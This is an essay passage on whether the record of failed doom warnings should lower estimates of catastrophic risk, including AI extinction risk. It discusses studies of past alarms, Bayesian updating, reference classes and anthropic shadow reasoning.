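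With only 31 cases, that result is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 40 to 75 per cent. The list also leaves out warnings that never became controversial, either because everyone accepted them or nobody listened. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that nearly all warnings fail, at least for those about chemicals, drugs and radiation.

Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was sound. Warnings were more often valid when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from a government agent or a campaign group. They were also more often valid when the news was not already full of health threats. Among Mazur's cases, heavily hyped warnings were as likely to be valid as quieter ones. This is a problem for the debunking version of the argument, which treats a noisy panic as a sign that people are merely indulging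 a taste for fear.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, started from the sceptics' own examples. They gathered 88 cases that critics had described as needless alarm or over-regulation, and checked each against scientific reviews. Only four met their definition of a false positive. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second *Late lessons* volume, print a verdict for every case, and the verdicts add up as follows:

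| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence not settled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm on which no regulator acted | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only one of several harms | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Precaution involved a rival risk | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The figure of four is too low for testing premise 2. Hansen and Tickner wanted to know how often regulators act needlessly, so they excluded alarms that no regulator had acted on. One of these was the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which is a clear false alarm. They also required at least "high confidence" that an activity was harmless before calling an alarm false, which left many doubtful cases unsettled.

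Hansen and Tickner's other verdicts can also be disputed. Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that they had labelled risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for instance by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. His objection has some support, since their list counts the flavouring MSG as a real risk, which few food scientists would do. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

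Even if Cox is right about half of the 28 "real" risks, 14 genuine dangers would remain, including the ozone hole and second-hand smoke, in a collection made up entirely of alleged false alarms. The critics who supplied the examples evidently didn't check them very carefully. But because the sample contains only alleged false alarms, we can't use it to estimate what share of all warnings are false. It also doesn't support the chapter's conclusion that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives", since nobody had counted the false negatives in the same way. The agency's search for false positives for the first volume was fair but weak. It invited industry representatives to send in cases of needless precaution and received none that it considered suitable.

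Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, reached the opposite result. For *The Global Warming Alarm*, they searched the literature and asked experts for past episodes similar to the alarm over man-made global warming. They received 71 suggestions and kept 26, all of them forecasts of human catastrophe caused by people's effects on the physical environment. Each had support from experts, politicians and the media, and came with calls for strong action. In their judgement, none of the 26 forecasts was accurate.

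In a 2013 blog post, the statistician Andrew Gelman found Green and Armstrong's general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". One weakness is the question they asked, because a person who already thinks of climate change as an "alarm" will think of other false alarms when looking for similar episodes. Green and Armstrong planned to consult experts with differing views, which would reduce that bias without removing it.

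Another weakness is that the result depends heavily on who judges the warnings. Mercury in fish is one of the 26 failures. PJ Media's *Past Alarmism and the Future of Manmade Global Warming* (2011) says that forecasters wrongly extrapolated from high doses to low ones, and so frightened mothers away from a healthy food. Hansen and Tickner class the same case as a real risk, though they took it from Mazur, whom they cite as calling it a false alarm. Each verdict is defensible, because mercury poisons people at high doses and the dispute is about ordinary portions of fish.

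Acid rain is a similar case. An American government assessment in 1996 found damage to spruce and fir forests high in the eastern mountains, but no known damage yet in most other forests. Warnings of harm to sensitive forests were therefore right, while warnings that forests everywhere were dying were wrong. A table with four cells can't show that a warning was right about the danger but wrong about its size.

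In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) counted only forecasts of climate apocalypse. Of the 79 they collected, 48 had passed their dates by the end of 2020 without the predicted catastrophe. They caution that apocalyptic forecasts "are observed only in their failure", since people can look back only on the ones that didn't come true. They also found that scientists mention uncertainty far more often than other forecasters do, and that forecasts that mention it get less attention online. The apocalyptic forecasts people remember are therefore likely to be the more reckless ones. A critic who quotes them may be right about those forecasters but still have learned little about what climate scientists expected.

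### Failed reassurances

People who list failed warnings seldom list failed assurances that all was well, though some of those did enormous harm. In January 1954 American tobacco companies told newspaper readers across the country that they believed their products were not injurious to health. The World Health Organization estimates that smoking killed about 100 million people in the twentieth century.

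In October 1924, after workers making the lead additive for petrol had died in New Jersey, the chemist Thomas Midgley washed his hands in it in front of reporters to show that it was safe. The following year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that the poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before people noticed. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021. Midgley later led General Motors' work on CFCs, which he also presented as perfectly safe.

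In 1898 British factory inspectors described the harm that asbestos dust did to workers, but Britain did not ban asbestos until 1999. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* puts the deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, in the hundreds of thousands. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan warned a gathering of central bankers that new kinds of lending had made a severe financial crisis more likely, and several of them thought him old-fashioned. In May 2007, sixteen months before Lehman Brothers collapsed, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke said he did not expect the trouble in subprime mortgages to spread significantly to the wider economy.

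These cases are as hand-picked as the coffee example. Doctors who said the measles vaccine was safe were right, and so were engineers who said a new bridge would stand, but nobody keeps a list of correct reassurances like these. So the cases don't show that reassurances are usually wrong, but they do count against treating reassurance as a neutral position that needs no argument. Some reassurances also came from people with money at stake. Hansen and Tickner cite leaked documents showing that companies routinely recruited scientists and politicians to deny risks, whether or not the risks were real. An optimist could fairly answer that campaigners have careers and donations at stake too.

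### Smaller harms and larger ones

The blogger algon33, in *The doomers were right*, goes further and claims that the warnings optimists laugh at were mostly correct. The essay begins with an imaginary critic who lists old scares, including Socrates' complaint that writing would weaken people's memories and the scare about coffee. algon33 replies that coffeehouses did foster revolutions, and that television and the internet did leave people less able to read difficult books. In algon33's view, people today don't mind such losses because they no longer value what disappeared, such as the ability to recite Homer.

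When the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong, commenters raised two objections. The first was that the essay also picked its cases selectively. Other people had wrongly predicted that Dungeons & Dragons would turn children into Satanists, or that the year-2000 bug would cause mass death. The second was that the fears that came true were mostly of cultural decline or limited harm, while the warning about AI is that everyone will die. On this view, the essay's cases support warnings that something valuable will be lost, but not warnings that the world will end.

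The second objection is largely right, but it applies to both sides. A writer who cites coffee, cranberries and comic books to cast doubt on a warning of extinction also judges a very large fear by small ones. Some of the fears that proved justified were also larger than the objection implies. Tobacco killed people on the scale that Ehrlich predicted for famine, though over a century instead of a decade.

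The hit rate does seem to fall as the predicted harm gets larger:

| Class of warning | Cases counted | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| Public alarms about health hazards, 1948–71 | 31 | 18 |
| Expert warnings of mass death | No systematic count | Some |
| Dated forecasts of climate apocalypse | 48 | 0 |
| Warnings of human extinction | No systematic count | 0 |

Warnings of mass death most need a count, and they don't have one. The failed warnings include those of famine in the 1970s and of a swine flu epidemic in 1976. Hansen and Tickner recount that twelve soldiers at a New Jersey base fell ill that January with a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated 40 million Americans, and the epidemic never came. The correct warnings include those from doctors in the 1980s that AIDS would kill on a vast scale, and it has killed more than 40 million people. In 2007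 virologists in Hong Kong described the coronaviruses carried by horseshoe bats, together with the trade in wild animals in southern China, as a time bomb. Alexander adds the Second World War and the Black Death, although it is hard to think of anyone who forecast the Black Death.

These examples come from memory, so they can't show how often such warnings come true. They do show that at least some forecasts of mass death have come true, although no forecast of apocalypse has.

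Warnings about air war made between 1918 and 1939 could be counted as either hits or false alarms. Palladium quotes the British politician Stanley Baldwin telling Parliament in 1932 that European civilisation would be "wiped out" in the next war, chiefly from the air. Clement Attlee, a future prime minister, feared the same unless governments restrained air warfare. The war came within seven years and killed perhaps 70 million people. Baldwin was right about mass death but wrong that civilisation would end. He was also wrong about the means, since by Palladium's estimate new weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths.

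The number of extinction warnings that have come true could only ever be zero. There are also fairly few cases to count if one leaves out religious prophecy and includes only warnings in which an expert described a mechanism and gave a date. Some of the best-known warnings had no date. In 1950, for example, Szilard described a hydrogen bomb wrapped in cobalt, whose fallout might kill everyone on Earth. Palladium lists this among the failed apocalypses, on the ground that weather would spread the fallout too unevenly to reach everybody. That is a good physical reason to doubt Szilard's warning, but the warning was never tested, because nobody built the bomb.

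## Turning a record of failures into a probability

Tornado warnings are worth heeding even though most are false alarms. Nobody has the figures to make a table for catastrophes like the one for tornadoes, but invented figures are enough to show how far a warning should raise the probability of a danger.

### One warning

Suppose that people fear 10,000 different dangers, and that 1 per cent of them are real. Experts warn of 90 per cent of the real dangers and 10 per cent of the unreal ones:

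| | Real danger | Unreal danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| No warning | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |

Of the 1,080 warnings, 990 are false, or about 92 per cent. But a warning still raises the chance that a danger is real from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent (90 / 1,080). If the experts don't warn of it, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent (10 / 8,920).

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same answer without the table:

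odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Here it is 90 / 10 = 9. The odds that the danger is real are 1 to 99 before the warning, so they are 9 to 99 afterwards, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of one in twelve.

On these figures the optimist is right that the new warning is probably false. But the fact that warnings usually fail is no reason to worry less after the warning than before it. Worrying less would make sense only if experts were more likely to give a warning when the danger was unreal than when it was real. The 8 per cent is the success rate of past warnings, so it already takes the warning into account. A pessimist who raises it because experts are worried counts the same warning twice.

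A second expert who reached the same view independently would multiply the odds by nine again, bringing them to 9 to 11, a probability of 45 per cent. In practice experts read one another's papers, so the hundredth signature on an open letter adds much less evidence than the first.

Warnings carry no information if people are as likely to warn of unreal dangers as of real ones. If the experts warned of 90 per cent of each, they would issue 9,000 warnings, 99 per cent of them false, and the probability that a danger was real would still be 1 per cent after a warning. The debunking version of the track-record argument is, in effect, that warnings of doom are like this.

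Counting failures can't test that claim. Suppose the experts are as discerning as in the table, but only one danger in a thousand is real. They then issue 9 true warnings and 999 false ones. About 99 per cent of the warnings fail again, yet each one raises the probability that the danger is real almost ninefold. Distinguishing these experts from people who warn of nearly everything requires a count of the unreal dangers they didn't warn about, which lists of failed predictions leave out.

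### A run of failures

In these examples the share of real dangers was an assumption, but people who make the inductive version of the argument want to estimate from the record how often warnings come true. If ten warnings have all failed, the simplest estimate is zero out of ten. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* mentions the argument that the base rate for human extinction is zero, and calls this "only mild comfort". Zero can't be the right estimate, because the same method would give zero after a single failed warning, and one failure doesn't prove that the next warning can't come true.

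The usual remedy is to start with a spread of possible rates and narrow it with the evidence. Let *p* be the share of warnings of some kind that come true. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians often use when they know very little, spreads belief over the values of *p* in proportion to:

p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(−1/2)

Statisticians call this curve a beta distribution and write it as Beta(0.5, 0.5). It is symmetrical, so before any evidence comes in, the next warning has an even chance of coming true. If each warning comes true with probability *p*, the chance that *n* of them in a row fail is (1 − p)^n. Bayes' rule says to multiply the two expressions, which gives:

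p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(n − 1/2)

This is Beta(0.5, n + 0.5). The mean of Beta(a, b) is a / (a + b), so after *n* failures the chance that the next warning comes true is:

0.5 / (0.5 + n + 0.5) = 1 / (2n + 2)

One can also ask how high *p* could be without making the record very surprising. If *n* failures in a row had only a 1 per cent chance, then (1 − p)^n = 0.01, and so:

p = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

| Failures in a row (n) | Estimate, 1/(2n + 2) | Estimate for someone who began at 1% | Rate at which the run would have a 1% chance |
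|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% | 0.83% | 37% |
| 100 | 0.50% | 0.33% | 4.5% |

The third column uses a Beta(0.5, 49.5) prior, which has a mean of 1 per cent. Ten failures bring the Jeffreys estimate down from 50 per cent to 4.5, but they hardly change an estimate that began at 1 per cent. Most of the fall in the Jeffreys estimate comes from its very high starting point. The 4.5 per cent is poor evidence of danger, because it is largely left over from the assumption of even odds. Ten failures aren't strong grounds for optimism either, since they would not be astonishing even if a third of such warnings came true.

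A longer list of failures lowers the estimate only slowly. The 48 expired forecasts of climate apocalypse listed by Rode and Fischbeck give an estimate of 1 per cent and an upper figure of 9 per cent, before any allowance for the bias in such lists. Reducing the estimate to one in a million would take about 500,000 failures in a row. Anyone who calls a danger negligible therefore needs another reason, such as knowledge of how the harm would have to come about.

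The formulas also assume that the cases are independent and alike. If Ehrlich repeated his famine forecast in twenty interviews, it still counts as one failure. The fact that a rope has held ten climbers is weak evidence that it will hold a car. Forecasts of extinction raise a further problem, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

### A count of inventions that might have been feared

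In 2023, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff applied both formulas to the history of technology in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do, and the study was about AGI that surpasses people. Freitas-Groff called this first attempt rough. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, gave it a second prize of $37,500 in an essay contest.

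Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those that could plausibly have threatened something like extinction. The published estimates imply about 91 such inventions, or 10 if grouped into distinct kinds. None caused extinction in its first ten years. The chance that the next such invention will do so is therefore 4.5 per cent counting kinds, or 0.5 per cent counting inventions. If the true rate were 37 per cent per kind, or 5 per cent per invention, there would have been only a 1 per cent chance of a record with no extinctions. The estimates of 4.5 and 0.5 per cent differ by a factor of more than eight because of how finely one person divided the same history.

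Freitas-Groff expects even the lower estimates to be too high, because the method starts from even odds and ignores everything else we know, including that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The count also covers inventions that somebody in 2023 could imagine having feared. Perhaps few of them alarmed anyone at the time, so the count is at best a proxy for the number of warnings.

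The study also uses several other classes. The table gives some of the results for a fifty-year period. The geometric mean multiplies the values together and takes a root, so one very large value affects it less than it affects an ordinary average.

| Class | What Freitas-Groff measured | Average | Geometric mean | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New dominant species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% | 0.5% | 67% |
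| Feared inventions | Chance that the next one causes extinction | 3.9% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| Product defects | Share of products with a serious defect | 2.3% | 0.06% | 58.5% |
| Known extinction risks | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0.0004% | 0.056% |

The estimate for the class of new dominant species starts from the spread of humans around the world. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after people arrived. No other great ape has done anything similar, so Freitas-Groff also divides this figure by eight, the number of great ape species, to get 6 per cent. Dividing by the 450 primate species instead gives 0.1 per cent. These divisions seem hard to justify because they treat an AI as no more likely to resemble humans than to resemble orangutans, when the worry is about an AI that would outclass us as we outclass the other apes.

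The known extinction risks include asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so these figures rest on more evidence than the others. Freitas-Groff still thinks they are too low as a guide to the risk from AI, because an AI pursuing a goal, unlike an asteroid, might look for survivors. The product defects come from American recalls of cars and meat and from drugs that manufacturers withdrew. Freitas-Groff gives this class little weight because a defect such as faulty brakes in a car model is so unlike human extinction.

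Estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes are combined. Freitas-Groff concludes that the danger is too probable to dismiss as far-fetched, but that most of the classes don't support a probability above 50 per cent. That seems a fair reading, but the highest estimate is more than 1,600 times the lowest, so the range is compatible with almost anyone's view. The same method gave much higher figures, between 5 and 60 per cent, for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control.

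### One event in many classes

Freitas-Groff's estimates vary so widely because of what philosophers call the reference class problem. The couple waiting for their kitchen faced the same problem when they had to decide which kitchens to count. Choosing the narrowest class doesn't solve it. To estimate how long a 60-year-old man who smokes and cycles to work will live, one can look at other smokers who cycle, as long as there are enough of them. But if one keeps adding facts about him, he ends up as the only member of the class, and nobody yet knows how long he will live.

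Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects versions of every main account of probability, though many philosophers thought it affected only accounts that define probability as frequency. Suppose we define probability as a person's degree of belief. If the rules of rationality allow that person to ignore every frequency, it is unclear why anyone should act on the resulting number. Hájek's own answer is that probabilities are always conditional on some description. On this view, we can ask how probable it is that AI will kill everyone given that people have predicted doom before, or given what engineers know about these systems, but the question makes no sense without some such condition. The two answers may differ without either being a mistake. This removes the paradox, but anyone deciding what to do must still choose a description.

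Insurers can manage the reference class problem because they predict accidents for millions of drivers and can check whether their classes work. Roth and Tolbert argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) that statistical methods can greatly reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. Human extinction is an individual case, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast it with car insurance in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say that no suitable reference class exists for AI extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also states that history offers no precedents "or even close analogies". Instead, it reports a forecast from users of the site Metaculus, who as of March 2026 gave, on average, a 5 per cent chance of human extinction or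 near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points.

### The quarrel over the outside view

Psychologists have good evidence that reference classes improve some forecasts. They distinguish the inside view, a forecast from the details of the case, from the outside view, a forecast from how similar cases turned out. *Inside vs. outside view* illustrates the terms with an example from Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo about a team designing a school curriculum. Kahneman had belonged to such a team, which expected to finish in about two years but took eight. After the team made this estimate, one member recalled that roughly 40 per cent of similar teams had given up and that the rest had taken seven to ten years.

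The dispute about extending this method to unprecedented events dates back to at least October 2005. In a mailing-list exchange that month titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, one participant proposed collecting cases in which somebody had predicted an event unlike anything before it, and finding out how often the event happened. Another objected that if the class of cases isn't obvious, "you can't make one up and call that an 'outside view'". This objection of principle is regrettable, because the proposed data would have been very useful here.

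Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) presents the objection most fully. The experiments that support the outside view concern tasks like homework. Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, as they said they usually had in the past. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. The past essays are as similar to the new one as they are to each other, and presumably the same causes are at work each time. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone has a comparable set of past cases for AI that can improve itself.

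Yudkowsky gives his own debate about AI as an example, since its participants chose three different reference classes. A blogger called taw grouped the belief that AI will suddenly transform the world with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, and said that none of them had ever come true. The economist Robin Hanson compared AI with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth than the last. The human population doubled every 230,000 years among hunters and every 860 years among farmers, while the modern economy doubles about every 15 years. Hanson extrapolated that the next change would bring a doubling time of a week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would compare AI with the origin of life and the origin of human design. Taw's class suggests that nothing much will happen, Hanson's that the whole economy will speed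 up, and Yudkowsky's that a single AI will leap ahead of everyone.

Yudkowsky calls this exchange "reference class tennis", and other examples are easy to find. *The AI Messiah* likened fear of AI to failed religious prophecies. A reply compared it instead with the position of the Aztecs, whom a string of earlier false alarms would not have protected when the Europeans arrived. According to *Inside outside view*, if one person forecasts the effects of the internet from agriculture and another from television, they have no way to settle their disagreement.

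Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and had spent a good deal of time on Yudkowsky's arguments. He thinks the outside and inside views differ by degree. An outside view groups cases by surface features widely known to be useful, while an inside view relies on more abstract ideas and longer chains of inference. Hanson would therefore ask how well abstractions like "intelligence" and "self-improving" have worked in earlier forecasts.

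Yudkowsky doesn't really have an answer to that question. He is right that studies of homework don't justify ignoring arguments about AI. But he proposes reasoning from causes to "weak, vague predictions", and nobody has measured how well that works either.

Treating a reference class as only a starting point avoids most of the dispute over which class to use. Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician, writes in *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes* that most competitive forecasters start from historical classes because stories about the future tend to be too specific and too simple. Freitas-Groff also starts with a class and thinks one should then adjust for the arguments about the particular case. He sees some use in "reference class tennis", in which people trade competing comparisons, because it shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. For example,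 the more someone worries about AI, the more they are probably thinking of what humans did to other animals.

This defence depends on being able to adjust, and *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, an essay from early 2026, doubts that current evidence allows it. We should expect to see another year without catastrophe whether AI will end in disaster later or institutions will keep it safe. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and people's estimates barely change. A commenter objected that the inhabitants of a planet that had never suffered an impact could still work out what a Moon-sized meteor would do to it. The author replied that the inhabitants would agree on the physics, whereas the dispute about AI is over which mechanism is at work.

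The essay is right about quiet years, as long as the feared disaster needs AI far more capable than any in use. It is less convincing about evidence in general, because rival theories of AI can predict different results for tests that people can run. The essay allows for this by suggesting that the two sides agree beforehand on early signs they would interpret the same way.

People who agree about the evidence can still reach very different probabilities if they start from different classes. Suppose two people study the case for AI risk, and both judge that such evidence is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. One starts with Freitas-Groff's ten kinds of feared invention, at 4.5 per cent, and ends at 19 per cent. The other starts with the 91 separate inventions, at 0.5 per cent, and ends at a little under 3 per cent. To settle their disagreement, they would have to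 ask why each invention did not cause a catastrophe and whether the same reason applies to AI.

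## What survivors can learn from having survived

Premise 3 of the track-record argument, that our own survival did not filter the record, is plainly false for warnings of human extinction, because nobody would be left to look back on a correct one. Some writers conclude that the failure of all such warnings proves nothing. The blog Cold Button Issues argues this in *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a reply to the essay that likened fear of AI to failed religious prophecies. Its argument is that only survivors can count failed doomsdays, so for all we know "doomsday preachers may be great at their job". A later post, *we live in the luckiest timeline*, even claims that survival gives us "basically zero insight" into the probability of such risks.

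This objection does not excuse the Malthusian forecasts, because most people would have survived Ehrlich's famines and could have confirmed that he was right. A commenter on *we live in the luckiest timeline* makes the same point about any disaster that would have killed at most a quarter of humanity. The commenter says that drawing lessons from the absence of such a disaster is like reading tea leaves, especially if one ignores the two world wars, which did happen.

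Even a nuclear war would probably leave witnesses. Taylor (2023), in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, relays Michael Vassar's argument that if nuclear wars were common and people usually rebuilt afterwards, most people would live after one and find traces of it. The objection therefore matters only for catastrophes that leave no survivors, or almost none.

### The case for a hidden bias

An observation selection effect occurs when people can see only evidence that is compatible with their being there to see it. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) described one in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* Physicists had asked whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven, New York, might set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical disaster in which a bubble of space would drop to a lower energy state, spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

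Earth has survived billions of years of violent collisions caused by cosmic rays, but this doesn't by itself show that such collisions are safe, because observers will always find that their own planet has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom argued that even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the few observers left would still have long, quiet histories behind them.

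Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, put numbers on the bias with a simple model. Suppose that a supervolcano erupts during some past period with probability *P*, and that humans survive an eruption with probability *Q*. Given that we are here, the probability that one erupted is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković sets *P* at 0.5 and *Q* at 0.1. Imagine 1,000 planets like ours. The volcano erupts on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. If the inhabitants judged by their own histories, they would on average put the risk at 9 per cent when it was 50 per cent. They would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The gap widens as eruptions become deadlier. If nobody can survive one, no inhabited planet has an eruption in its past, however common eruptions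 are.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) named and developed the idea in *Anthropic Shadow*. The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that nobody could observe because they would have left no observers. People also use the term for the claim that being unable to observe these catastrophes makes us underestimate risk. According to *Papers by Nick Bostrom*, the editors of *Risk Analysis* chose the paper as the best of the year.

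### A bound from the date of Earth's formation

Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence that this bias could not affect. Astronomers know that no other planet in the solar system has turned into a black hole, because they would still detect its pull on its neighbours' orbits. They can also see plenty of stars more than ten billion years old. These facts suggest that several kinds of disaster are rare. They don't show whether vacuum decay is rare, because it would travel as fast as light and nobody could see it coming.

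For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Many habitable planets formed earlier. If vacuum decay were frequent, nearly all observers would live on those early planets, because few of the later ones would last long enough to produce any.

If a region of space suffers a decay every τ billion years on average, the chance that it is still intact after *t* billion years is e^(−t/τ). If τ is 1, a planet that forms 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang is about 60 times less likely to reach any given age than one that forms after 5 billion years (e^4.1 ≈ 60), so it would be a strange coincidence to find ourselves on such a late planet. Tegmark and Bostrom used this reasoning to rule out an average interval below 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence, and below 1.1 billion years with 99.9 per cent confidence.

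Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom estimated that the yearly risk of catastrophe from particle colliders is at most one in a trillion, because nature produces the same kinds of collisions at least a thousand times as often as colliders do. They added that this limit does not cover dangers that people create with new technology, such as engineered microbes.

### Thomas's rebuttal

Everyone accepts the arithmetic of the 550 planets. The dispute is over whether it should lead the people living on them to raise their estimates. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that it should not. He starts from the principle that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and that whether they could easily have had different evidence does not matter in itself.

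In the main example, Supervolcano, one Earthling lives in each generation. Before each generation there is a chance *P* of an eruption, which life survives with chance *Q*. Jack, who lives in a late generation, knows *Q* and can see from the rocks how often volcanoes have erupted. Thomas says that if the record is long enough, Jack should be confident that *P* is close to the frequency he observes. On the shadow view, Jack should suspect that *P* is higher than that.

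Two analogies make the shadow view attractive. In the first, Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, so she learns nothing about how many small fish are in the pond. In the second, David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but that isn't evidence that the diet is good for the heart. Similarly, Jack could not have found a fatal eruption in his past.

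Thomas reverses both verdicts by changing the background. If Sarah knows that somebody designed her net to catch every fish in the pond, its large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. If David chose ten people at random when they were young, and all of them lived to 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Sarah still could not have caught a small fish, so this limitation is not what made her evidence worthless in the original story. One also has to ask what can be learned from the net having large holes, or from these people having reached 100. Jack can learn a good deal from there being a late generation at all, because few planets with frequent fatal eruptions ever have one.

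Thomas argues that Jack's position is an ordinary one by building up to it from a simpler case. Jacob tosses a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. His dog sometimes barks when she sees heads, but this time she never does. Her silence would suggest that there were few heads if Jacob hadn't counted them, but he has, so it adds nothing and he should trust his count.

Jill lives on Mars and studies the history of Earth. Eruptions correspond to the heads in Jacob's case, and fatal eruptions to the barks. She would have been alive to record a fatal eruption, and she finds none, so she should trust the observed frequency just as Jacob does. Jack and Jill can know all the same facts about Earth, Mars and each other. The only difference is that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill", and neither fact seems relevant to volcanoes. So Jack should reach the same estimate as Jill.

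### How the two effects cancel

The factor of 5.5 is real, but Thomas argues that a second effect cancels it. Suppose that *Q* is 0.1 and that Jack finds one eruption in eleven periods. He wonders whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two or one in eleven. Imagine a million planets of each kind:

| | Chance of 1 in 2 | Chance of 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
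| Still inhabited after eleven periods | 1,393 | 391,000 |
| Inhabited, with exactly one past eruption | 537 | 38,600 |

Of the planets that still have people, 39 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the safer ones have a record like Jack's. If Jack takes his survival for granted, his record favours the higher risk by about four to one. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. But his survival favours the lower risk by about 280 to one, because so few of the dangerous planets still have anyone on them. Together, the two effects give odds of 72 to one for the lower risk, exactly the odds Jack would get by treating the eruptions as coin tosses and ignoring survival.

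Thomas finds the same mistake in a 2019 paper by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, who estimated the natural risk of extinction from the 200,000 years that humans have existed. Humans were about a million times more likely to survive that long if the yearly risk was 1 in 100 million than if it was 7 in 100,000. The three worried that this comparison might mislead if a species needs a very long time to become able to study its own past, because any species that does so will then find a long one. Thomas answers that a long past is still evidence of low risk, even if no one could have studied a shorter one.

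By the same reasoning, Tegmark and Bostrom did not need to use the date of Earth's formation. Vacuum decay has not reached us in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, and Thomas calculates from this alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the average interval is at least 4.5 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom's method gave a weaker lower bound of 2.5 billion years.

### Five dangerous episodes

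A smaller example shows how much is at stake. Suppose humanity has come through five episodes, each of which would have killed everyone if it had gone wrong. Beforehand, the risk per episode was equally likely to be 50 per cent or 1 per cent. The chance of surviving all five is:

- at 50 per cent risk: 0.5^5 = 0.031
- at 1 per cent risk: 0.99^5 = 0.951

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the risk is the high one is now 0.031 / (0.031 + 0.951), or about 3 per cent. On the shadow view, people who ask the question will have survived in either case, so they learn nothing about the risk from having survived, and the probability stays at 50 per cent. The chance of extinction in a sixth episode is therefore 2.6 per cent under ordinary updating and 25.5 per cent on the shadow view, about ten times as high.

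Choosing between these answers requires a rule for reasoning about one's own existence. *How to Select Observers* (2020) warns that changing the assumptions can completely change such effects, and asks anyone who invokes them to state all their assumptions. Philosophers mostly argue about two rules.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in the actual world. Under the self-indication assumption, you also treat a possible world as more probable the more observers it contains, because it has more people you might have been.

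Taylor uses the doomsday argument to explain the difference between self-sampling and self-indication. Suppose it is equally likely that a billion or a trillion humans will ever live, and you learn that you are among the first billion. Under self-sampling, you should now favour the smaller total by a thousand to one, because only one person in a thousand would be that early if a trillion were to live. Under self-indication, you would already have favoured the larger total by a thousand to one before learning this, so you end at even odds. Both rules have uncomfortable results. Self-sampling leads people to expect an early end for humanity on very little evidence, and self-indication makes them confident, before they have looked, that the universe is crowded.

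The two rules mostly agree, however, on the question of survival. Taylor applied both to a cold war that carried either a 99 per cent or a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and under each rule survivors had odds of 90 to one in favour of the lower risk. The table shows the results of applying both rules to the five episodes. It assumes that if humanity survives, as many people live after the episodes as before them, and that where there are many inhabited planets, all of them face the same risk.

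| How survivors reason | Probability of the high risk, one inhabited planet | Probability of the high risk, very many inhabited planets |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | 3% | 3% |
| Self-sampling from everyone who ever lives | 3% | 6% |
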